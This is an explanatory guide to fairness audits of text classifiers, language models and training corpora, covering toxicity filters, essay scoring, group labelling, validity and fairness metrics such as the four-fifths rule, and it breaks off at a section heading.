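# Auditing text classifiers, language models and training corpora for fairness

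## What a fairness audit of a text system is

A fairness audit of a text system examines whether software that processes language works worse for some groups of people than for others. The auditor is independent of the system's developers and reports the findings to people who can act on them. The groups are mostly protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as sex, race, religion or disability, on which unequal treatment is restricted by law or at least contested. Audits are long established in finance, healthcare and food safety but are newer in software. The term "algorithm audit" originally referred to methods of detecting discrimination on online platforms (Ojewale, Steed et al., *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, 2024), but researchers now use it for almost any independent assessment of an automated system.

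### What there is to audit

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text a label or a score, such as "toxic" or "suitable for interview". Websites use classifiers to moderate what people post. Probably the best known is Perspective API, a free service that scores how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run it since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times was among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Jigsaw's own early tests, the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it contained the word "gay". Such a word, which names or signals a group, is called an identity term. A forum that deletes high-scoring comments would delete one in which a man introduces himself this way. The service closes on December 31,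 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but a decade of research relies on its scores.

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue or answer whatever text a user enters. The same model can do many tasks. A recruiter who pastes in a résumé and asks for a rating from 1 to 10 is using the model as a classifier, and can then use it to write the rejection letter. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found language models biased by disability status, gender or educational background when they screened CVs and biographies. In 2025 a US court let job applicants pursue an age-discrimination claim together against Workday, which supplies employers with software that can "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches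 Next Stage*, 2025). The court did not rule on whether the software discriminates.

A corpus is a collection of texts that developers use to train or test a system. Essay scoring shows why people audit corpora. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how Texas scores written answers in its state school tests, called STAAR, with a program trained on earlier students' answers and the marks that people gave them. The program can reproduce those markers' habit of undervaluing certain kinds of writing, and it has no examples of kinds of writing that were missing from the sample. In New Jersey, a scoring program alone marked about 90 percent of the essays in earlier state tests, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. A parents' advocate there worries about students with unusual writing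 styles, which the corpus may not represent well.

Errors can also spread between classifiers, corpora and language models. Developers used Perspective to remove "toxic" text from the corpora used to train language models, and researchers then used Perspective to score those models' output. If the classifier wrongly rates harmless sentences about gay people as toxic, the filter removes them from the corpus, and a model that avoids the subject gets a better score.

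### From a score to a decision

Perspective only outputs a number between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the forum chooses the threshold above which the software acts. A guide to using Perspective with the forum software Discourse gives the example of a friendly message to a friend, with a swear word in the middle. At the default settings, the software flags the message if it uses the standard toxicity score, but not if it uses the separate score for severe toxicity. The forum's operator therefore decides part of what counts as an offence by choosing the score and the threshold.

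A Perspective score of 0.8 can mean much less than an 80 percent chance that a comment is toxic, because Jigsaw scaled the scores against a test set in which half the texts were toxic, and few real forums have that proportion. Suppose that 80 percent of the texts scoring 0.8 in the test set were toxic, or four toxic texts for every harmless one. On a forum where 5 percent of comments are toxic, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1, so among comments scoring 0.8 there would be four toxic ones for every 19 harmless ones. A comment with that score would then have a 4 in 23 chance of being toxic, or about 17 percent.

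Once there is a threshold, every decision falls into one of four cells. The numbers here are invented and describe a forum with 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic.

| | Comment is toxic (100) | Comment is harmless (900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above the threshold: software removes it** | True positive: 80 rightly removed | False positive: 90 wrongly removed |
| **Score below the threshold: comment stays** | False negative: 20 wrongly left up | True negative: 810 rightly left up |

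Raising the threshold moves comments from the top row to the bottom one. Fewer harmless comments disappear and more abuse stays up, and no setting gets rid of both errors unless the classifier separates the two kinds of comment perfectly. A fairness auditor fills in the table once for each group. Say that 100 of the 900 harmless comments mention being Muslim, and that 40 of the 90 wrongful removals fall on them. Those writers lose 40 percent of their harmless comments and everyone else loses about 6 percent, while the forum's overall figure is an unremarkable 10 percent. (The formulas that turn such gaps into a single number, known as fairness metrics, come later.)

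"Positive" means only that the software detected the property it is meant to detect, which may be good or bad for the person concerned. In moderation, a false positive silences a speaker, and a false negative leaves abuse up for its target to read. In résumé screening, where the property is "suitable for interview", a false negative denies a qualified applicant an interview. An auditor who brings habits from moderation to hiring may therefore focus on the wrong type of error.

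The columns of the table depend on the correct label, which for text is nearly always somebody's judgement. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but the instructions for the people who labelled the training texts let either condition suffice. Texas requires its essay-scoring program to agree with human markers as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible standard for consistency, but it does not protect against a prejudice that the markers share, because the table would count the prejudiced mark as correct.

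Some systems have a third outcome, which is to refer the text to a person. The Texas program calculates a confidence value for each score and refers essays with low values, often those on the border between two marks. It also refers essays whose vocabulary does not overlap with the training answers. People read at least a quarter of all answers, and their marks are final. An audit of the program alone would therefore miss part of how students are marked.

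### Allocative and representational harm

Allocative harm, also called allocational harm, is the unfair withholding of a resource or opportunity from a group. A screening program causes allocative harm if it ranks a résumé lower for listing the presidency of a disabled students' society and the applicant misses an interview as a result.

Text causes representational harm when it demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to acknowledge that it exists. The harm occurs even if nobody uses the text to make a decision about a person. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives usable definitions. A stereotyping sentence treats the members of a group as alike, as different from outsiders, and as more or less genuine members according to some trait, as in "Gay men are not very masculine." A demeaning sentence presents a group as different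 in order to lower its standing, without making any trait a test of membership. Erasure disregards differences that matter to people, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing." A flattering generalisation is still a stereotype under these definitions, so a program that searches only for hostile wording will miss it.

One error can do both kinds of harm. When a filter deletes "I am a gay man", the writer loses a chance to speak, and the filter treats the name of his group as an insult.

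The harm is hard to classify when a system works less well for some people, such as an essay scorer that makes more mistakes with a regional dialect. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) counts differences in performance as representational harms, while *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts them in a separate category, "capability fairness". The choice of category matters less than whether anyone checks what happens to people afterwards, which researchers have seldom done. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocative harm as a reason for the work and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

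### Audits, benchmarks and red teaming

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. Accountability means that those who build or use a system must answer for its effects and face consequences. Auditing a text system mainly involves estimating a stated property for someone who can act on the estimate. For example, an audit could estimate how much more often a forum's filter, at the threshold the forum uses, removes harmless comments that mention Islam than other harmless comments. The forum's owner can act on that estimate, whereas the question "Is this filter biased?" is too vague to guide an audit.

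A benchmark is a fixed set of test texts with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An auditor may well use one, but its score describes performance on those texts, which may differ greatly from the comments or résumés the system processes in use. The score also becomes outdated as the language and the system change, and nobody in particular is accountable for a poor one.

In red teaming, people deliberately try to provoke failures. Suppose a red team finds 40 résumés that a screening model accepts with a man's name and rejects with a woman's. Those cases prove that the failure exists, but an employer cannot use them to work out whether it affects one applicant in ten or one in 100,000, because the team searched where it expected trouble. To estimate that share, an auditor would draw résumés from the employer's real pool of applicants. Red teaming is still a good way to find out what to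 audit.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to use the word "audit". *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems as they operate within larger settings, says an audit should have an independent auditor, systematically follow a standard or certification, and assess the whole system. Most of the work it covers lacked an external, independent auditor, and it concludes that these audits look more like evaluations. Birhane and colleagues require no certification, but they exclude academic studies that treat fairness in the abstract and aren't connected to any accountability outcome. Their definition is more useful for text systems, because requiring a settled standard would probably exclude much of the work worth reading. Still, advocates of a stricter definition are right that using the word loosely can do harm. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*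 (2026) warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to a bad system.

### Internal and external auditors

Birhane and colleagues classify auditors as internal if they have a contractual relationship with the organisation under audit, and external if they don't. Internal auditors include consulting firms hired by the company and members of its own staff who are separate from the team that built the system. They answer to the company and typically aim to limit its liability and check that it complies with the rules. They can often see training data, logs and the model's inner workings, and question the people who made it.

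External auditors, such as journalists, academics and civil society groups, have no contract with the company they audit. They answer to the public or to the people they represent. They usually have black-box access at most, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. The company may also retaliate against them when they publish.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent "third-party" auditors with deep access to a company's confidential information, under terms agreed with the company. By the contract test, those auditors are internal. Since authors use these labels differently, it is safer to ask who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication than to rely on the label.

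Lack of access to a model's internals may hinder a fairness audit less than it seems. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and found that more queries and more computing power improved estimates of a fairness gap more than access to the model's internals did. Their fairness test used small classifiers and synthetic numerical data, so the result may not apply to text.

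In Texas, both the state education agency and a school district have checked the scoring of state tests. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a study on the Texas Education Agency's website, used a full random sample of answers and called the scoring "accurate, reliable, and fair". The Dallas school district, which had doubts, asked for human rescoring of 4,600 tests in 2024, and about 44 percent received higher marks. These findings can both be true, because the district paid $50 for every test whose mark did not rise. It therefore had reason to send only the tests most likely to have been marked too low, and its result can't be used to estimate an overall error rate. Both parties had a stake in the result. The agency had the better sample, while the district was independent but had a sample more like the failures a red team collects.

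### The decisions an auditor makes

Roughly in order, an auditor has to decide:

1. which system to examine, in which version and for which use;
2. which harm to look for, and which groups might suffer it;
3. what the system ought to achieve, and how large a gap would be unacceptable, before seeing any results;
4. which texts to test it on, who judges the right answers, and how to tell which group a text concerns;
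5. which of the four cells matters most, and which fairness metric captures it;
6. how many texts it takes to trust the number;
7. who receives the result, in what form, and what they can do about it.

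## Choosing the harm, the groups and the test data

"The filter is unfair to Muslims" can mean at least three things. The filter may delete harmless comments that mention Islam, delete harmless comments that Muslims write on any subject, or leave up comments that abuse Muslims. Each complaint needs different test texts, and a filter can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a filter that ignored every comment containing the word "Muslim" would never wrongly delete one of those comments, but it would leave up every insult that used the word.

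To get a measurable question, an auditor has to name the people at risk, the decision that harms them and the people to compare them with. An auditor who asks how much more often the filter deletes harmless comments that mention Islam than other harmless comments still has to decide which other comments to count. That choice can determine the result. Suppose the filter deletes 12 percent of harmless comments about Islam, 12 percent of those about Christianity and 4 percent of those about neither. An auditor who compares the two religions finds no gap, while one who compares Islam with "neither" finds a gap of 8 percentage points. Both findings are correct, because the filter doesn't single out Islam but deletes harmless comments about either religion three times as often as those about neither.

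Researchers often skip this step. Of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed in 2020, 32 percent gave no apparent ethical reason for the work. Some papers used "racial bias" for prejudice that a text expresses and others for prejudice against the text's author, so two papers on "racial bias" might have nothing in common. Blodgett and colleagues' advice to define the term has had limited effect. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from the previous ten years and found that 155 had no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical one. (They also found 151 papers on gender and only 36 on religion, so the forum's auditor has less earlier work to draw on than an auditor of gender bias.) Work on cross-cultural bias, a smaller field, does a little better. Of the 20 papers covered by *On The Conceptualization and Societal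 Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), three quarters defined bias concretely, though fewer than half gave clear moral reasons for their choices.

The auditor also has to decide how a fair system would behave. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, examined 90 bias tests for language models and could not tell what the desired outcome was in 22 percent of them. One published item asks a model to fill the gap in "People who came from ___ are pirates" and treats a preference for some countries as ethnic bias. But Somalia has a coast and Austria does not, so a model that rated the two equally likely would have to ignore geography. An auditor may want that, but has to say so, because a low score could otherwise reflect either prejudice or knowledge of geography.

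Other faulty items come from confusion about what a stereotype is. Some test makers counted any common belief about a group, and others only negative beliefs. Blodgett and several co-authors criticised benchmark items for this inconsistency in 2021, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found it again two years later. Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) distinguish stereotypes from insults in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*. The sentence "[Group] are the worst kind of people" insults whichever group is named, whereas a stereotype has to be a belief that people in a given culture already associate with that particular group. Inserting "Norwegians" into that sentence therefore doesn't test for stereotyping.

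### What the number stands for

Nobody can observe unfairness directly, and social scientists have the same difficulty with intelligence and social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) propose borrowing the social scientists' method, measurement modelling. Measurement modelling separates the abstract concept, or construct, from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns the concept into a number. Every such procedure rests on assumptions, and the method consists largely of writing them down and testing them.

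Their clearest example comes from American healthcare. Hospitals wanted to offer extra help to the patients who most needed care, and their software used the cost of care as a measure of need. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to treatment. In one such program, only 18 percent of the patients selected for help were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem, because the software could still have chosen the wrong patients.

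Jacobs and Wallach then ask whether a measurement is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed. They cite a New York teacher who received 6 out of 100 from a scoring model one year and 96 the next. With language models, an auditor who only repeats the same request can think a measurement more reliable than it is. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked language models to guess people's race or gender from their names. When they repeated the request for 200 names, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same label every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 99.5 percent of the time. Yet one rewording of the request made Haiku refuse to label 99 percent of the names.

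Even a perfectly reliable measurement can be consistently wrong. Validity is how well a measurement captures what its users think it captures, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The examples below use a hypothetical audit that measures how much more often a filter wrongly deletes Muslims' comments than other people's.

| Aspect of validity | Question | How it might arise on the forum |
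|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the result look plausible? | A gap of 60 points on a forum where nobody has complained deserves a second look. |
| Content | Does the number cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Counting deletions misses comments that the software hides or delays. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other trusted measures of the same thing? | Moderators who reread a sample by hand find a similar gap. |
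| Discriminant | Is it picking up something else? | The gap vanishes among comments on the same topic, so topic may explain it. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that played no part in the calculation? | Muslim users win more of their appeals against deletion. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support substantive theories about the concept? | The gap widens after the filter is retrained on comments from a hostile forum. |
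| Consequential | What happens when people use the number? | The forum closes the gap by deleting more harmless comments from everyone else. |

A measure can be more valid on some rows than on others, and published tests of text systems have trouble with at least two. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite work in which benchmarks meant to measure the same bias gave conflicting results, which is a failure of convergent validity. They also found that 61 of the 90 tests examined only a general language model, before it was put to a particular use. In 2023 they knew of no study that clearly linked such results to the behaviour of text-generating systems in use. An older kind of test looks for stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues,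 2022) reports that a 2021 comparison found no correlation between these tests and bias in actual tasks. It is therefore safer to test the whole system at the point where it makes its decision.

### Finding out whose text it is

A text can be by members of a group, about them, or in a dialect associated with them. A Muslim's comment on football is by a Muslim but not about Muslims, and an insult about Muslims may come from someone outside the group. Balkır and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied whom texts are about, which is easier to tell than who wrote them. Auditors will therefore find the least ready-made test data for complaints from writers.

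The best way to find out which group a writer belongs to is to ask them. Jacobs and Wallach recommend self-report where it is available, partly because race and gender are contested categories whose meaning varies between cultures and over time. Self-report still introduces errors, because a form may not offer the category someone would choose, and people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. Pipal and colleagues cite health research in which missing answers about race distorted researchers' estimates of disparities. Most forums and employers also don't have this information for every text, and some people have good reason not to give it to them.

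Auditors often fall back on names to infer people's gender, race or ethnicity. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the errors this can cause. In a survey of nearly 20,000 social science authors, the error rates of name-based tools ranged from 4.6 to 86 percent. The tools misidentified people who described themselves as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55 to 75 percent of the time, against less than 10 percent for white, Chinese and Korean people. Pipal and colleagues note that every gender tool in that survey misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. An auditor also can't assume that an error rate from one setting holds in another, since Andrea, for example, is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's in Germany. To learn how often a tool is wrong about a forum's users, an auditor has to ask some of them how they identify.

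Discarding ambiguous names introduces another error. Some groups have more distinctive names than others, so a rule that accepts only confident guesses removes a larger share of some groups. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) found that such a rule overestimates the share of white authors in the US. Errors also add up when an audit combines several guesses. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models were given only the names on 263 profiles from the social network X. They got gender right for 94 percent and race or ethnicity for 69 percent, but they got every attribute right, including age, for just 23 percent. Such guesses would be a poor basis for auditing how a filter treats older Black women, because that audit needs all three attributes.

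Names are easier to defend when the audit concerns perception. A résumé screener has only the résumé to go on, so a name can affect its output only through what the name suggests, and the auditor needs names that readers in the relevant country reliably associate with a group. The auditor can test whether the screener treats Lakisha differently from Emily without knowing whether a real applicant called Lakisha is Black, though that would matter for counting how many Black applicants the screener rejected.

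Dialect is a third signal. African American English, also known as African American Vernacular English or African American Language, is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, as in "He be driving" to mean that he drives habitually. Balkır and colleagues explain that the standard detector for it was trained on tweets paired by location with census figures on race. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues ran this detector on C4, a corpus of web pages, and showed a sample of the results to three native speakers. The speakers recognised features of the dialect in 44.7 percent of the texts scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those scored 0.9 or higher, so the usual remedy of raising the threshold would have made this sample worse. Many of the misidentified pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

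Even a perfect dialect detector would not identify a writer's race. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) points out that not all Black people use African American English and not all of its users are Black. An auditor who finds a gap between dialects should report it as that, rather than as a gap between races.

Identity terms are the easiest signal to use, since anyone can search for "Muslim". The search finds texts that mention the group, so it suits the first complaint about the forum. It would be a poor test of the second, because most of what Muslims write doesn't mention their religion. It also misses abuse that avoids the word, such as a remark about headscarves, and searching for terms for other groups can return irrelevant matches like "black coffee". Reading a random sample of the matches shows how many are irrelevant. Estimating how many relevant comments the search missed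 is harder, because they may be rare among the thousands it didn't return.

### How wrong group labels shrink a gap

Random mistakes about group membership make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, that the filter wrongly deletes a share *a* of A's harmless comments and *b* of B's, and that a proportion *e* of the group labels are wrong in each group, regardless of whether the filter deleted the comment. The comments labelled A are then a mixture of A's and B's, and so are those labelled B:

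observed gap = [(1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*] − [(1 − *e*)*b* + *ea*] = (1 − 2*e*)(*a* − *b*)

If the true rates are 20 and 10 percent and one in five group labels is wrong, the observed rates are 18 and 12 percent, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If half of the labels are wrong, the gap disappears. An auditor who knows *e* can recover the true gap by dividing 6 by 0.6, provided that the assumptions hold.

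The measured gap shrinks much more when one group is small. Suppose Muslims wrote 100 of a forum's 1,000 harmless comments, with the same deletion rates as before and the same 20 percent of comments mislabeled in each group. The auditor labels 80 of the Muslims' comments correctly but also labels 180 of the other 900 as Muslim, so more than two thirds of the comments labeled Muslim are by other people. The observed deletion rates are about 13.1 percent for comments labeled Muslim and 10.3 percent for the rest, a gap of 2.8 points instead of the true 10.

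Real errors are less regular than this. Pipal and colleagues tested name-based labels on 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where voters can state their race when they register. In the sample, 73.3 percent of Black voters and 20.4 percent of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. They then hid the stated race and estimated the gap using the race each tool predicted. Labeling errors would affect estimates for other outcomes, such as deleted comments, in the same way.

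| Source of the racial labels | Voters labelled | Labels that were correct | Estimated gap (true gap: 52.9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 99.9% | 63.5% | 19.5 |
| Surname and neighbourhood | 99.6% | 74.1% | 28.9 |
| pyethnicity, trained on full names of voters | 100% | 78.5% | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 25.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 33.8 |

With every tool, the estimated gap was between 36 and 65 percent smaller than the true gap. A more accurate tool did not always give a better estimate. Pyethnicity labelled more voters correctly than the method using surname and neighbourhood, but its estimate was further from the true gap. The surname-only method labelled 82 percent of Black voters as white, which explains most of its failure.

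Haiku's accuracy looks high partly because it declined to label half of the voters, including three quarters of the Black voters. Its refusals also inflated the estimated age gap. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the gap was about 10.3 years using Haiku's labels. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were unusually young. The rule that errors shrink a gap therefore holds only when the errors and the missing labels are unrelated to the outcome.

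Some tools give a probability for each race instead of a single guess. Using those probabilities as weights produced worse estimates in this test, which understated the gap in party registration by 58 to 81 percent. BIRDiE, a statistical method that estimates race and outcome together, came within about 3 points of the truth. But it assumes that among people of the same race and area, the outcome is unrelated to the name. That is plausible for party registration but much less so for résumé screening, where the software may be reacting to the name itself.

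### Template sentences, swapped signals and real texts

An auditor can avoid guessing anyone's group by writing the test texts. In a template test, the auditor writes a sentence with a gap, such as "[Name] feels angry", and fills it with names or identity terms from different groups. Kiritchenko and Mohammad built a well-known set of this kind in 2018 for programs that rate the emotion in a text. They found that some systems gave different intensity scores to sentences with African American and European American names. In 2021, Röttger and others published HateCheck, a set of short posts for testing hate-speech detectors. It includes harmless posts that mention a group, and Balkır and colleagues cite it as evidence that detectors wrongly flag such posts.

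Templates give the auditor almost complete control. The group signal is certain, the rest of the sentence is constant, and the right answer is usually obvious. But few people write sentences like these. A filter may handle "I am a Muslim woman" correctly and fail on a long, sarcastic comment with two spelling mistakes and a quotation from somebody else. The result can also depend on the wording. Seshadri and others (2022), cited by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, tested templates by rephrasing them without changing the meaning, and an auditor can do the same with little effort. It can also be unclear what a difference between groups means. Dev and colleagues, for example, associate Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentences about race with dehumanisation, erasure and stereotyping.

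Counterfactual substitution applies the same idea to longer or more natural texts. The auditor changes only the group signal in a résumé or comment and checks whether the output changes. The next section gives the formulas. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 language models this way in two experiments. In one, he put different first names into 211 short biographies and asked the models 39 yes-or-no questions about the people described. In the other, he wrote 35 texts in both standard American English and African American English, keeping the content the same.

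The two experiments gave opposite results on hiring. All 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average, but rated the writers of texts in African American English *less* hireable, by 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected only the bias that is easiest to check, since any auditor can swap Emily for Lakisha. The names experiment supports this in a small way, because 18 models also rated people with Black names less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. An employer who tested only the effect of names on hireability would have concluded that the models slightly favoured Black applicants.

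The dialect result is larger and more worrying, but it rests on 15 of the 35 pairs of texts, because Törnberg used the other 20 only for questions about toxicity and anger. Some of the features he used, such as "ain't" and dropping the *g* in "-ing", also occur in casual speech by people of every race, so the models may partly have been penalising informality. A third version of each text, in casual standard English, would help to separate the effect of dialect from that of informality. He also chose the most racially distinctive names he could find, and ordinary names might have smaller effects. He queried the models in early 2026, and auditors should expect to have to test newer ones separately.

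Swapping one group signal for another can change more than the group. Gautam and colleagues mention that Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class, so a test that swaps Kevin for a Turkish name changes the implied class as well as the implied ethnicity. Using many names for each group reduces this problem if their other associations vary. Some swaps also change the facts, as in the sentence about pirates, or produce an implausible text, such as a Methodist's account of fasting for Ramadan.

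Dialect needs even more care, because a model may react to a clumsy imitation in a way it would not react to the real dialect. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), researchers hired 13 people who described themselves as proficient in African American English to rewrite the test questions, and a second speaker checked each rewrite. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), annotators compared original tweets with versions that had been translated into standard English and back. They judged whether the meaning had stayed the same and whether the result sounded natural or imitated. Those two checks are a sensible minimum for any rewritten test text.

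Real texts have none of these problems. A random sample from the forum contains the slang, topics and mistakes that the filter will process, in the right proportions, and it is the only one of the three kinds of test data that can show how many people the filter affects. But it controls for very little. If Muslims on the forum write more about war than other users do, and the filter removes comments about war more readily, real texts will show a gap that swapping names would not. Muslims still lose comments as a result, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the gap as an artefact. A good audit would use real texts to measure the harm and swapped texts to find out whether the group signal causes it. Somebody also has to decide which of the real comments were harmless, and those decisions can be biased.

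### When the "correct" labels are biased

As with the Texas essays, an audit will miss any prejudice that the classifier shares with the people who wrote the "correct" labels. Suppose a forum has 1,000 harmless comments in African American English and 1,000 in standard English. Annotators wrongly mark 200 of the first set and 50 of the second as toxic, and a classifier trained on such labels deletes the same 250 comments. An audit that compares its decisions with the annotators' labels will find no mistakes, even though it has wrongly deleted 20 percent of the comments in African American English and 5 percent of those in standard English.

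There is good evidence that annotators make this kind of mistake. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and others found in 2019 that toxicity labels in widely used datasets correlated with features of African American English. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Davidson and two colleagues found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Those classifiers are now outdated, but an auditor who reuses the old datasets as test data inherits any bias in their labels.

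Sap and others also ran an experiment in which they told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in. These annotators were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive. Its words had not changed, so at least part of the disparity came from the labelling. The experiment can't establish which set of labels was right, since people who know a tweet's dialect might excuse a real insult. In 2022 Sap and others found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would delete Black users' harmless comments and leave up abuse against them.

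Recruiting annotators from the group concerned helps, but they will not always agree. The three native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether a text contained features of their dialect, with a kappa of 0.75 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce). Kappa fell to 0.19 on whether a text was appropriate for a language model to generate, and to −0.02 on whether it was stereotypical or harmful. A majority vote would hide these disagreements by giving each text a single "correct" label. An auditor can instead keep every annotator's answers and calculate the gap once for each annotator's labels. If the filter looks fair by one set of labels and unfair by another, the people who receive the audit need to know.

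Many researchers now have language models label texts, which is faster and cheaper than having people do it. Törnberg's results suggest that this could bring back an old bias against African American English, because 18 of the 19 models he tested were more likely to call a message toxic when it was in that dialect. Switching to another company's model would probably not help. He also warns that researchers are unlikely to discover the bias through the usual check of comparing a small sample of the model's labels with human ones. Before relying on a model's labels, an auditor should give it matched pairs of texts that differ only in dialect and see whether the labels change.

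## Measuring unequal treatment in a text classifier

An auditor with reliable test texts and labels can count the four outcomes for each group and compare them. In an invented example, a forum removes every comment its classifier flags, and an auditor samples 1,000 comments about group A and 1,000 about group B.

| | About group A | About group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic comments** | 200, of which 160 flagged | 100, of which 80 flagged |
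| **Harmless comments** | 800, of which 120 flagged | 900, of which 45 flagged |

Each of the common metrics compares a different fraction of these comments.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged comments ÷ all comments | 28% | 12.5% |
| True positive rate | Flagged toxic comments ÷ all toxic comments | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Flagged harmless comments ÷ all harmless comments | 15% | 5% |
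| Precision | Flagged toxic comments ÷ all flagged comments | 57% | 64% |

The classifier catches the same share of abuse for both groups, so it meets the equal opportunity standard, which requires equal true positive rates. It fails a stricter standard, equalised odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. A harmless comment about A is three times as likely to be removed as a harmless comment about B.

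The name "equal opportunity" can mislead on a forum, because the positive outcome there is deletion and the people with a grievance are those who wrote harmless comments about A. The amount of harm can also differ when the rates are equal, since 40 toxic comments about A stay up, compared with 20 about B.

Demographic parity requires equal flag rates regardless of what the comments say, and the classifier fails this test too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes demographic parity as a standard choice for audits with black-box access. An auditor can measure it without knowing which comments were really toxic, but without that knowledge the result is hard to interpret. The forum removed 155 more comments about A than about B. Toxic comments account for 80 of the difference and harmless ones for 75, but only someone who has read the comments can tell.

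### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of the group that receives the favourable outcome. The group's impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. On the forum, the favourable outcome is that a comment stays up. This happens for 72 percent of comments about A and 87.5 percent of comments about B, so A's impact ratio is 0.72 / 0.875, or 0.82.

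Auditors often compare this ratio with 0.8, a threshold that comes from US employment law. In the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, four federal agencies said they would generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure works against a group whether or not the employer intends it. The forum's ratio is slightly above 0.8, so it passes. If the auditor compares flag rates instead, the ratio is 0.125 / 0.28, or 0.45, and the forum fails by a wide margin.

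The first calculation is closer to the wording of the rule, but it gives a ratio near 1 when the unfavourable outcome is rare, even if one group faces that outcome far more often. If a forum removed 5 percent of one group's comments and 1 percent of another's, the impact ratio would be 0.96, although the first group's comments were five times as likely to be removed. The rule works better in hiring, where employers reject most applicants and a small gap in selection rates produces a low ratio. For a forum, an auditor should report both removal rates and say which outcome the ratio counts.

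The guidelines combine the four-fifths rule of thumb with a statistical test. A gap that passes the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, while a gap that fails may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. For example, an employer who accepts six of ten women and eight of ten men fails the rule with an impact ratio of 0.75, but accepting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.875, which passes.

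The guidelines don't prescribe a formula. A common one divides the gap between the two selection rates by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance:

*z* = (*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>)]

Here *p* is the selection rate of both groups together, and *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the group sizes. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if *z* is above about 2. The employer's *z* is only about 1. The forum's is 0.155 / 0.018, or about 8.6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Flag rates also give 8.6, so unlike the ratio, the test doesn't depend on which outcome the auditor counts. The test doesn't show how much harm the gap does or what caused it.

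### Why error rates and precision conflict

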